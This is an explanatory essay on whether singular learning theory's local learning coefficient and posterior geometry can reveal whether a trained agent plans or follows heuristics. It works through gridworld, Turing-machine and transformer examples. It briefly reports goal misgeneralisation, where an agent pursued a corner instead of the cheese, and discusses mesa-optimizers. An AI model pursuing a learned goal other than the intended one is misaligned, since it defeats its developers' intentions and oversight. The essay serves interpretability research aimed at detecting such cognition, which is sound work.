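# Can the geometry of the Bayesian posterior show whether a trained agent plans? World models, goals and heuristics in parameter space

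## What does it mean to look for planning in the geometry of a posterior?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It offers ways to measure how fast a network's performance worsens as its parameters move away from their trained values. Some AI safety researchers hope these measurements can reveal what happens inside a trained agent, in particular whether it plans towards a goal or acts on a collection of learned rules.

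No published study seems to have taken one agent that demonstrably plans and another that demonstrably follows rules, and told them apart by the geometry alone. The existing work consists of the theory, some results on networks trained on other tasks, and two studies from 2026 of an agent in a small gridworld, a simulated board on which the agent moves from cell to cell.

### Two agents with the same behaviour

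A convenient example is the gridworld in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), where a network is trained to steer a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. The board has 11 by 11 open cells with a wall around the edge. The mouse moves one cell up, down, left or right, and the reward for reaching the cheese shrinks with every step.

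Suppose two agents have mastered this task. One has an internal map of the board. It works out where different sequences of moves would lead, then makes the first move of the shortest route to the cheese. The other only compares its position with the cheese's, moving up if the cheese is higher, left if the cheese is further left, and so on. It never works out where a move would take it.

On an empty board the rules do as well as the plan, because any step that brings the mouse closer lies on some shortest path. There are 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese on different cells. If the two agents break ties in the same way, an observer could watch both of them in every one of these positions and see no difference. Put a wall across the middle of the board, though, and the agent that compares positions may walk up to the wall and push against it until time runs out. The planner goes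 round, at least if its map has room for walls in the interior. (A planner that had met only empty boards might do no better, which is worth remembering when people take planning to guarantee good behaviour in new places.)

The agent's goal can also be ambiguous. If the cheese always sits in the top-left corner during training, an agent that heads for the corner and an agent that heads for the cheese behave alike. Elliott and colleagues recount earlier work in which a network trained this way kept going to the corner after the experimenters had moved the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Whether an agent has learned the wrong goal is a separate question from whether it plans, since it could plan its way to the corner or get there by habit.

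In a gridworld, a tester can add walls and watch what the agent does. With a larger system, the tester doesn't know which new situations will matter and can't try them all. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda on how motives and goals form in AI systems during training, starts from the problem that safe deployment requires confident claims about inputs unlike those in the tests, while the same behaviour fits several kinds of underlying cognition. An internal measurement would help if it could narrow down these possibilities before the agent meets an unfamiliar input.

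### Working definitions

A planner chooses actions by computing the consequences of possible future actions and comparing them against a goal. A heuristic bundle is a collection of learned rules that each tie a class of situations to actions, without computing consequences. The second term is adapted from *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks. One of its questions is how far agents trained on reward model their environment and how far they are just "a big bundle of learned heuristics".

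A world model is internal structure that represents how the environment changes in response to actions. A planner needs one, whether it comes from training or from a programmer. But evidence of a world model is not enough to show that a network plans, because the network could use even an accurate model only to predict what it will see next, and choose its actions by a set of rules. Goal-directed structure is a looser notion. It means that some part of the network represents an outcome and steers the choice of actions towards it, so that changing this part would make the agent pursue a different outcome.

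All of these definitions concern what happens inside the agent, but others are based on behaviour. *Garrett Baker salary to study the development of values of RL agents*, a funding proposal, summarises one by Orseau and colleagues. They call a system an agent if it is best described as optimising some utility function, and a device if it is best described by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and they use Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each. This is a sensible way to decide how to talk about a system, but on an empty board it must classify both mice the same way, because it uses only their moves.

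Real agents may well combine planning with heuristics. A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by rules of thumb, and a network could do the same. Planning of some kind does seem to arise in training. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of an agent trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and reports evidence that the agent learned to plan although its training method gave it no explicit model of the environment. Baker points to similar evidence from Jenner and colleagues of look-ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero.

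Shard theory suggests another sort of mixture, in which an agent need not pursue one coherent utility function and may have many desires that different contexts activate. Quintin Pope, one of its leading proponents, discussed the theory on the podcast AXRP (2023). Baker describes something like this mixture in Craftax, a game-like environment that rewards an agent the first time it unlocks each achievement. After the agent discovered that placing a plant was an achievement, it placed plants all the time, although only the first one earned a reward. The range of situations in which it placed them had grown suddenly, and it shrank gradually with further training until the agent placed only one plant.

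If agents are mixtures, asking whether an agent plans is probably too coarse. It is better to ask in which situations, and over how many steps, the consequences an agent computes affect what it does.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network's parameters are a long list of adjustable numbers, which we can treat as a single point w in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network performs at w, and training adjusts w to reduce it. Training ends at one point, but to study geometry we have to look at the region around that point, and the posterior gives us a systematic way to do so.

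The Bayesian recipe begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters before any data come in. After n examples the posterior is

p(w | data) ∝ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w),

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, so the exponential is just the probability of all the data according to the network at w. Small differences in loss add up quickly. With 1,000 examples, a disadvantage of 0.01 in average loss multiplies a parameter's posterior density by exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. For an agent trained on reward, Elliott and colleagues put regret in the place of loss: the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return that the agent's policy gets. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes.)

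In the textbook case, the posterior becomes bell-shaped around the single best parameter as data accumulate. This requires that different parameters give different behaviour and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks meet neither condition. For example, one of the smallest two-layer networks multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so a whole curve of parameters gives the same behaviour. Degeneracy means that parameters can change in some directions with little or no change in loss.

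### The local learning coefficient

Counting flat directions is too crude, because a direction can be nearly flat to various degrees and because flat curves can cross. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure degeneracy by volume. Take a point w* at which the loss has a local minimum, draw a small ball around it, and ask how much of the ball has a loss within ε of the minimum. Call this volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero so does the volume, and the leading behaviour always has the form

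V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume scales as ε to the power λ.

Suppose there is one parameter, w, and the excess loss is w². The loss stays below ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. The second loss is flatter near its minimum, so a wider range of w is nearly optimal.

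Now take two parameters and an excess loss of w₁²w₂². This is the loss of the small two-layer network above when the right answer is always zero (with inputs scaled so that x² averages 1). The loss vanishes on both axes, which cross at the origin. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the condition w₁²w₂² < ε picks out a cross whose arms get thinner towards the edges. Its area is

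4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

For small ε the logarithmic term dominates and the area behaves like 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). The LLC is therefore 1/2, as for w², but the multiplicity is 2 because the crossing adds a factor of log(1/ε).

The table gives the share of the range from −1 to 1 (or of the corresponding square) where the excess loss is below ε. It includes the ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

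| Excess loss | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 | 1 |

The exponent is harder to find for realistic losses. The general method is to change coordinates until the loss is locally a product of powers, which a theorem of Hironaka guarantees is possible. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule. If the i-th new coordinate appears with power kᵢ in the loss, and with power hᵢ in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, the LLC is the smallest of the numbers (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The losses in the three worked cases are already products of powers, so every h is zero. The rule gives 1/2 for the first case, 1/4 for the second,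 and a tie between 1/2 and 1/2 for the third, which is why the multiplicity there is 2.

Lau and colleagues interpret the LLC, when the multiplicity is 1, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters precisely enough to halve an already small error. For a model with d parameters whose loss is a quadratic bowl around the minimum, the LLC is d/2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a random nudge to the parameters is more likely to spoil performance where the LLC is large. More degenerate models have a lower LLC and are simpler in the theory's sense. This simplicity refers to volume in parameter space, so it need not match what a programmer would call a simple algorithm.

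Unlike measures of curvature, the LLC also does not change when the parameters are rescaled. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth and invertible local change of variables.

### From volume back to the posterior

The volume matters because a region's posterior weight is the total over all the parameters in it. If two minima have equal loss, the posterior puts more weight around the more degenerate one, and the ratio of the weights grows roughly as n, the number of examples, to the power of the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples, a valley where the loss grows as w⁴ gets about ten times the weight of one where it grows as w².

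The same link lets us estimate the LLC when we can't compute it algebraically. Lau and colleagues draw samples from a flattened version of the posterior, adding a pull towards the trained solution to keep the samples near it. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to ordinary gradient steps. To get the estimate, they subtract the loss at the solution from the samples' average loss and multiply the result by n/log n. With perfect sampling and no pull, this gives exactly 1/2 for a loss of w² and 1/4 for a loss of w⁴, but sampling in a large network is far from perfect.

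The two mice behave identically and so have equal loss, but their LLCs can differ because the LLC depends on the loss at neighbouring parameters. Suppose the two-parameter network instead outputs w₁w₂²x and the right answer is again zero. The loss is then w₁²w₂⁴, one of the examples that Lau and colleagues use. The network outputs zero for every input at both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no test of behaviour could distinguish the two points. But the loss is approximately w₁² near (0, 1), where the LLC is 1/2, and approximately w₂⁴ near (1, 0), where the LLC is 1/4.

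So two networks can compute the same function and have different geometry, and the hope of detecting planning depends on this. But neither point in the example plans anything, and their geometry differs only because of how the parameters enter the formula. A gap in LLC between two agents would show that their parametrisations differ in some way, and it would take further work to show that planning accounts for the difference.

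The LLC depends on the data as well as the network. If the loss covers only empty boards, any parameter change that affects behaviour only on boards with interior walls leaves the loss unchanged and counts as degenerate. So machinery that an agent never uses on the measured tasks will not raise its LLC on those tasks.

### Where a difference might show

The most direct candidate is total degeneracy, measured by a single LLC for the whole network. The LLC would differ between planners and heuristic bundles with the same performance if they needed systematically different amounts of precision in their parameters. It is not obvious which would have the lower LLC, because a planner can reuse one procedure on every board but has to contain a map and a way of comparing routes. An LLC estimate also means little without another model to compare it with. Lau and colleagues had no true value to check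 their estimates against for ResNet18, an image classifier, and they find the estimates useful mainly for comparing models that share a context and differ in one factor.

Another candidate is how complexity is divided among the parts of the network. One can compute a refined LLC for a single layer by letting that layer vary and holding the other parameters fixed. One can also measure a susceptibility, which is how strongly a posterior average responds to a small change in the data or environment. A planner might have a part that is used in every situation, whereas a bundle of heuristics has several parts, each used in one class of situations. In a further study of the gridworld, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue that susceptibilities reveal developments inside the network that one could not detect from the policy alone. Their claim is relevant to detecting planning, though it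 concerns internal structure in general.

The remaining candidate is the order of events in training. Elliott and colleagues define a phase as a stretch of training in which regret and behaviour stay roughly constant, and a phase transition as a rapid move to the next phase. They hold that a transition can replace the underlying algorithm, whereas on what they describe as the usual view, training refines and adds to the policies it has already produced. If they are right, the LLC of an agent that began with rules might jump when it acquired a planning procedure, perhaps even if its score on familiar tasks barely changed.

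This third idea assumes a correspondence between Bayesian learning and training that the other two mostly don't need. The theory describes how a posterior shifts as data accumulate, whereas training moves a single point by gradient steps. In the published dialogue *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain*, Baker assumes for the sake of argument that sampling from a posterior describes gradient descent adequately. Sudden improvements in generalisation then correspond to sudden changes in where the posterior is concentrated. Elliott and colleagues say that the precise relation between the two processes is still an open problem, and they use the correspondence to generate predictions to test.

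### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than the interest in agents. Sumio Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and explained the theory at length in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. His coefficient described a whole model in relation to the data. Lau and colleagues introduced a local version in 2023 that describes one trained solution, along with an estimator that runs on large networks.

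In the same year, researchers from singular learning theory and AI alignment proposed a programme called developmental interpretability. It aimed to understand a trained network by studying how it formed, as a biologist might study an embryo, and treated phase transitions as the steps at which new structure appears. The researchers conjectured that most of the sudden changes reported in training were phase transitions in singular learning theory's sense. At the time, the theory covered supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers, and little of it applied to agents that learn from reward.

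To close that gap, Baker proposed extending both the theory and the experiments to reinforcement learning and tracking how an agent's values develop during training. He had first tried a maze environment, but reward rose in one sudden step, and the algorithmic changes within that step were too subtle to suggest hypotheses. He therefore moved to Craftax, where changes of strategy are easy to see, though he acknowledged that evidence on how far ahead such agents look was limited. After Craftax, he planned to switch to a simpler environment that seemed likely to induce search or look-ahead, and to verify the look-ahead with checks like those Jenner and colleagues had applied to the chess network. He would then see whether look-ahead complicated the patterns of development he had found.

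That plan rightly includes an independent check that the agent looks ahead. Elliott and colleagues have since developed a theory for reward-trained agents, but they tested it on the open board with the cheese, where an agent can do well without looking ahead.

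## Why might planning leave a trace in that geometry?

The two-parameter network shows that solutions with the same behaviour can have different geometry, but its two solutions hardly count as different algorithms, so the case for detecting planning needs more argument. Two algorithms that a network could learn may produce the same behaviour and still constrain its parameters differently, because a small shift in one parameter may break the first and leave the second working. The LLC measures how tight these constraints are overall. If planners as a group constrain a network's parameters differently from heuristic bundles, the LLC should therefore carry some information about which one training produced.

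The link between algorithms and geometry can be stated precisely for a class of small computer programs, but extending it to planning relies on a looser argument about compression.

### Programs with a geometry

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) work with Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table that gives the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move for each combination of symbol and state.

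Such a program is discrete, so there are no nearby programs at which to measure the loss. Murfet and Troiani create some by letting a universal machine, which runs other machines from their tables, sometimes misread the table. Each entry becomes a probability distribution over possible values, and the ordinary program is the special case where every entry takes its proper value with certainty. Since the probabilities vary continuously, each correct program is a point in a continuous space with a loss and a posterior, so it has an LLC.

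Now run the program for a fixed number of steps. Some patterns of misreading change the final answer and others do no harm. The central theorem is that the shape of the loss around a program depends on counts of the harmful patterns, input by input. More exactly, the counts determine every term in the Taylor expansion of a polynomial H that has the same LLC as the loss. The curvature has an especially simple form. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of type i spoils the answer on input x. Then

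∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 E[gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The loss curves in every direction only if each type of misreading does harm in a pattern that no combination of the others can reproduce.

Murfet and Troiani work this out for a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. They run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. The program has 30 parameters, one for each way to misread an entry of its table. For 24 of these, no single misreading changes any answer. Of the remaining six, three do harm only on the string BA, and their effects there are in the ratio 1:2:1. A change in one can therefore offset a change in another, which removes two more directions and leaves only 4 out of 30 in which the loss curves. (The offsetting changes would need negative probabilities, so no noisy program could make them, but they still count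 in the curvature.) One of the 4 corresponds to the entry that keeps the machine in its accepting state once it has found an A. That entry matters on every string that begins with A, and the loss curves strongly when it varies.

So a program's internal structure affects both the geometry around it and the posterior, which in the long run favours the correct program with the lower LLC. But the theorem covers only Turing machines with a fixed set of symbols and states, run for a fixed number of steps on finitely many inputs with yes-or-no answers. Murfet and Troiani offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. It seems reasonable, since a network's parameters are also small parts of a computation, but a network has no table of instructions in which to count misreadings.

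### Planning as compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through options for one that scores well on an internal objective. A planner is one kind of mesa-optimizer. Part of the paper's answer concerns compression. For a single long and complicated maze, a list of every turn is a long description, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it might arrive at the general procedure even though it has only ever used the one maze.

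Hubinger and colleagues expect search to help when tasks differ widely in detail but share high-level features, as board positions in chess do. Search isn't needed for tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, and it wouldn't help a classifier trained on random noise, which has no common structure to exploit.

They also give a toy model of how variety matters. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. To build a network that can do x bits of optimisation for itself, training must spend f(x). It spends the rest on tuning responses in advance, spread evenly over the N situations. The total optimisation that each situation receives is

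(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose that f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The best choice of x is then N/2, as long as the budget allows it. With 2 kinds of situation the network should do 1 bit of its own optimisation, and with 20 kinds it should do 10. The square is an arbitrary choice here for illustration, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it. The result relies heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications.

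*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay whose author labels it highly speculative, makes a similar argument about an agent that plays platform games. If the height of its jump varies from level to level, the agent needs only one rule with an adjustable number. The task gets harder when features combine, for example when jumping also fires a projectile and the level contains fragile vases. Each combination may need its own response, and ten such features give 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. The essay argues that storing a response to each combination eventually becomes infeasible, so the agent has to work out its responses from a goal. A large network could probably store a thousand responses, so the argument applies only where the combinations exceed the network's capacity. The essay also predicts a period in which rules and planning share control of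 the agent, which would make the signal less clear.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair sketches what a theorem based on this intuition might look like. The problem is whether behaving like an agent implies being built like one. As a working hypothesis, Altair takes agent structure to consist of a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values.

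The sketch begins with a large class of policies and a varied class of environments. Each policy runs in every environment, and those that fall too far short of ideal performance are discarded. Some of the survivors may be look-up tables, which list an action for each possible sequence of observations and have almost no structure. With four possible observations at each step, a table needs more than a million rows for the tenth step alone, so a limit on description length removes the tables. The limit must leave room for at least one true agent, or no good policy will survive. Altair hopes to show that any policy that runs for a long time, performs nearly ideally and has a short description must have at least some minimum degree of agent structure, and that this minimum rises as these conditions become stricter.

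Altair says that this is not yet a conjecture, because "degree of agent structure" and most of the other terms still lack definitions. It may also be false, since there could be whole families of policies that do perfectly well without any agent structure. Altair's example of a maze without loops suggests how this could happen, because an agent can always reach the end by keeping to the left-hand wall, a very short rule that involves no planning.

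Hubinger and colleagues and Altair reason about description length, whereas the LLC measures volume in parameter space. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) helps to connect the two. It summarises a 2025 theorem by Urdshals and colleagues on codes that first describe a probability distribution and then use it to encode the data. If the model can represent the true distribution, one such code is about λ log n longer than encoding the data with the true distribution itself, where n is the number of examples and λ is the learning coefficient. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient of 5 means about 66 extra bits and a coefficient of 100 about 1,330.

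Two qualifications matter for planning. First, when Troiani and Murfet extend the comparison from this kind of code to all computer programs, they find only an upper bound on description length. A low coefficient guarantees a fairly short description, up to a constant, but a behaviour with a high one may still have a short description of some other form. Second, the coefficient in these theorems is the lowest LLC among all the parameter settings that produce the behaviour, and training may have found a setting with a higher LLC.

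### Rules against a planner: an invented example

Some made-up numbers illustrate what the compression argument would predict. Suppose a network faces k types of task, and that a heuristic bundle and a planner would both perform perfectly on them. The bundle needs a separate rule for each type, and each rule fixes 10 parameters, in the sense that the loss rises quadratically when any of them moves. Parameters that no rule uses are free to vary. Each rule therefore adds 10/2 = 5 to the LLC, for a total of 5k. The planner fixes 200 parameters for its map and its search, however many types there are, so its LLC is 100.

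With fewer than 20 types of task, the rules have the lower LLC, so the posterior favours them; above 20, it favours the planner. To leading order, each additional type multiplies the posterior weight of the rules relative to the planner by n⁻⁵.

This comparison becomes accurate only slowly as n grows. If the k types are equally common, a faulty rule does harm on only one example in k. The exponent stays the same, but effectively only n/k examples bear on each rule. Provided the loss is otherwise equally steep, the free energy of the rules (minus the logarithm of their posterior weight) is about 5k log(n/k), compared with 100 log n for the planner. The two are equal at about 32 types with 10,000 examples, and at about 26 with a million. Murfet and Troiani warn in general that such lower-order terms may matter a good deal when the posterior compares programs. If the agents also differed in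 performance, the posterior would trade regret against complexity.

A single LLC therefore can't identify a planner, because a value of 100 fits the planner and a bundle of 20 rules equally well. How the LLC changes with the number of task types is more informative. As that number increases from 10 to 40, the bundle's LLC rises from 50 to 200 while the planner's stays at 100. Researchers could look for this difference by varying the range of tasks.

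### Objections and replies

The example's weakest point is probably its assumption that rules have nothing in common. Real rules can share parts, such as a detector for walls or a circuit for comparing distances. Planners may also have to learn something new about each type of task. The table adds an invented example of each case to the original pair.

| Agent | LLC with k types | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 80 |
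|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 5k | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Rules with a shared part | 20 + 2k | 40 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| Planner | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Planner that learns a detail of each type | 100 + k/2 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 140 |

With sharing, the original planner's LLC becomes the lower one at 40 types instead of 20, and sharing can also remove the crossover altogether. The mouse that compares its position with the cheese's uses the same comparison everywhere on the board, so adding starting positions doesn't have to increase its LLC. The same is true of the agent that follows the left-hand wall. A flat LLC curve is evidence that one mechanism serves many tasks, but that mechanism might not compute any consequences.

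One reply is to choose tasks that are unlikely to have a short rule. Mazes with loops can defeat the wall-follower, and a reward for taking the shortest route would penalize it even in many mazes it can solve. This helps, but the network may still have found a short rule that the experimenters haven't thought of. It seems safer to treat slow growth as a reason to use other methods to look for planning.

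Planning also takes computation when the agent acts. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many steps before it produces an action, and that may be too few to compare long routes. The LLC doesn't penalise running time in the way it penalises precision. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour search, and a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. They also observe that training usually uses far more computation than running the finished model, and they think this makes heuristics the natural outcome for many of the models of 2019.

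Training might also never find a planner, even if the posterior favours one. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may not bring any benefit until a large part of it is in place.

A network with memory can escape the limit on computation because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, it can save intermediate results and continue from them at the next step. The evidence Bush and colleagues found in their Sokoban agent also suggests that training can produce some kind of planning. Besides, the difficulty of reaching a planner affects which agent training will produce, and we can measure a finished agent's geometry without having predicted which agent would result. If no planner fits into a given network, however, a low or slowly growing LLC in that network must have an explanation other than planning.

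It is also awkward that the LLC belongs to a parameter setting. A network could implement the same planner in a fragile way or a robust way, and the two versions might have different LLCs. Murfet and Troiani have a result on error correction that illustrates this. Allow only d of the parameters to vary, and suppose that the program still gives the right answer whenever the universal machine makes at most C misreadings of the corresponding kinds. The LLC for those parameters is then at most

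d / (2(C + 1)).

For the program that looks for an A, the 24 parameters whose single misreadings are harmless give an upper bound of 24/4 = 6 on the LLC. Without error correction, the bound would be 12. Error correction can therefore lower the upper bound on the LLC without changing the program's answers. The geometry also depends on the universal machine and on how the noise enters, much as a network's geometry depends on its architecture.

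The LLC could not differ between the two mice without this sensitivity, but the sensitivity also means that a fair comparison needs several planners and several heuristic bundles, all with the same architecture. The difference between the two groups has to be large relative to the variation within each group.

Finally, two different algorithms can have equal LLCs. Murfet and Troiani compare two machines that both look for an A. After finding one, the first machine stays where it is and the second moves left. They vary only the table entry that makes each machine switch to its accepting state when it reads an A. In both machines, only one single misreading is harmful, and it affects only the string BA. Near the correct program, H is approximately w²/6 in each case, so both LLCs are 1/2. The complete machines may still have different LLCs, because the calculation covers only one of their parameters.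 But it shows that measuring only one part of a system can miss a difference elsewhere. In the invented example, the tie extends to the whole network, since 20 rules and the planner both come to 100.

More measurements can sometimes break such a tie. If one measures the LLC on a single type of task, the bundle of 20 rules gives 5, because the other 19 rules are then free to vary. The planner still gives 100, if every task uses the whole of its machinery. (A planner that used only part of its map on easy tasks would give less.)

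The pattern of curvature is another source of evidence. Murfet and Troiani consider a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with a separate routine. A misreading in one routine can't affect inputs that go to the other. So if i belongs to one routine and j to the other, at least one of gᵢ and gⱼ is zero for every input, and the matrix of second derivatives has blocks of zeros between the two routines.

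A bundle of separate rules should have many blocks of zeros in its matrix, and a planner that uses the same search everywhere should have few. In a Turing machine the blocks are easy to find, because each entry in the table belongs to a known routine. In a neural network, several routines may use the same parameters, and nobody knows in advance how to group the parameters. A planner might also keep separate search routines for different kinds of task, and its matrix would then have blocks of zeros too.

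## Has the geometry told known algorithms apart before?

Researchers have estimated LLCs for several small networks when they could find out by other means what the network was computing. None of these networks was an agent, and nobody was asking whether they planned, but the results give some idea of how well the LLC separates known algorithms.

### Three shapes in an autoencoder

In the earliest case, one can work out the LLCs by counting. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This one compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers. It represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in the solutions that matter, the arrows form regular shapes.

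The hexagon has an arrow for every input. The pentagon has arrows for only five inputs and outputs zero for the sixth. A variant of the pentagon also has only five arrows, but it always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, which is that input's average value.

| Solution | Output for the sixth input | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | always 0 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | always 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
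| Hexagon | a reconstruction | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The network has 18 parameters: two for each arrow and an offset for each input. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions in which the loss rises and an LLC of half that, 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its offset can also move a little without raising the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7. The constant guess removes this extra freedom, because the sixth output is switched on and responds to changes in its arrow. The variant therefore has the same LLC as the hexagon, although it reconstructs one input fewer.

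The loss still separates these two solutions, but regret couldn't break such a tie between two agents that behave alike.

The pentagon has a lower LLC but a higher loss than the hexagon, so the posterior should favour the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon as data accumulate. To leading order, the switch should come at about 1,000 examples, based on the figures in the table. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that the main predicted transition occurs. They also found a similar pattern in ordinary training, where each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. They conjecture that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each of these sudden changes.

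### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to larger networks. They trained two transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other was a model with about 50,000 parameters that infers a linear rule from examples. They estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model.

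They then used separate tests to find what had changed in each stage. The language model had learned which word fragments tend to follow which by step 900, and common longer phrases by step 6,500. In the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. The tests found no significant change in the last stage.

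This is good evidence that the LLC can reveal changes inside a network, and the paper reports that ordinary measures of curvature didn't show such clear boundaries in the regression model. But the direction of the change was harder to interpret. The LLC fell during the first of the two stages that built the induction circuit, although one might expect new structure to raise it. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post by the research team, calls this fall mysterious. The boundaries also don't mark when a structure begins to form, since some of the circuit's components had started to work together in the previous stage, before there was any measurable sign of this in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

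In the regression model, the LLC fell over a much longer period, from step 40,000 to step 320,000. Many of the weights in one part of the network went to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. The model kept improving on typical inputs while it got worse on unusually large ones. Someone who saw only the falling LLC could easily have concluded that the model had found a simpler and more general algorithm.

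A falling LLC can accompany a real reorganisation too. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a transformer to sort lists of numbers and could tell from its weights which numbers each of two components handled. Their ranges overlapped at first, and the LLC fell when the components divided the numbers between them.

### A general method against stored cases

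*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the closest supervised parallel to a planner competing with a heuristic bundle. Each training sequence has a hidden task t, a list of eight numbers. The sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is another list of eight numbers and y is t₁x₁ + … + t₈x₈ plus noise. The transformer must predict each y from its x and the pairs before it, so it has to infer the task within the sequence.

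Carroll and colleagues trained networks on tasks drawn from a fixed set of M tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768. They trained one more network on tasks that never repeated.

There are two good ways to make the predictions. Ridge regression looks for the task that best fits the pairs so far, with a small pull towards zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Here the rows of X are the inputs so far, Y lists their outputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.125. The formula doesn't depend on which tasks were in the training set, so it works just as well for new tasks.

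The specialised method is called dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. It stores the M training tasks and gives the m-th of them, t_m, the weight

exp(−Σ (y − t_m·x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the pairs so far. Its estimate of the task is the weighted average of the stored tasks. No method has a lower expected error on sequences from the training set.

Suppose, for example, that each task is a single number, the only training tasks are 1 and −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the task as 0.5/1.125, or about 0.44. The stored-task method gives the task 1 about 3,000 times the weight of −1, so its estimate is 0.999. This is much more accurate if the sequence comes from the training set. But if the true task is 0.5, ridge regression will approach it as more pairs arrive, while the stored-task method will almost certainly stay near 1.

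Which method a network ended up with depended on M, and so did the route it took.

| Tasks in the training set | Course of training | Finished network behaves like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | directly to stored tasks | dMMSE |
| 6 to 8 | slight detour towards ridge | dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | towards ridge, then away from it | dMMSE |
| 182 to 256 | towards ridge, then partly away | something in between |
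| 362 or more | towards ridge, and no departure | ridge |

The detour shows up in the loss on new tasks, which falls and then rises again. This loss was lowest after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps with 16 tasks, and after 14,700 steps with 128 tasks.

### What complexity explains

It is not surprising that a network should end up with the more accurate method. What needs explaining is why it would approach ridge regression first and then abandon it. Carroll and colleagues appeal to the free energy, which for a region around a solution is roughly

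n × loss + LLC × log n.

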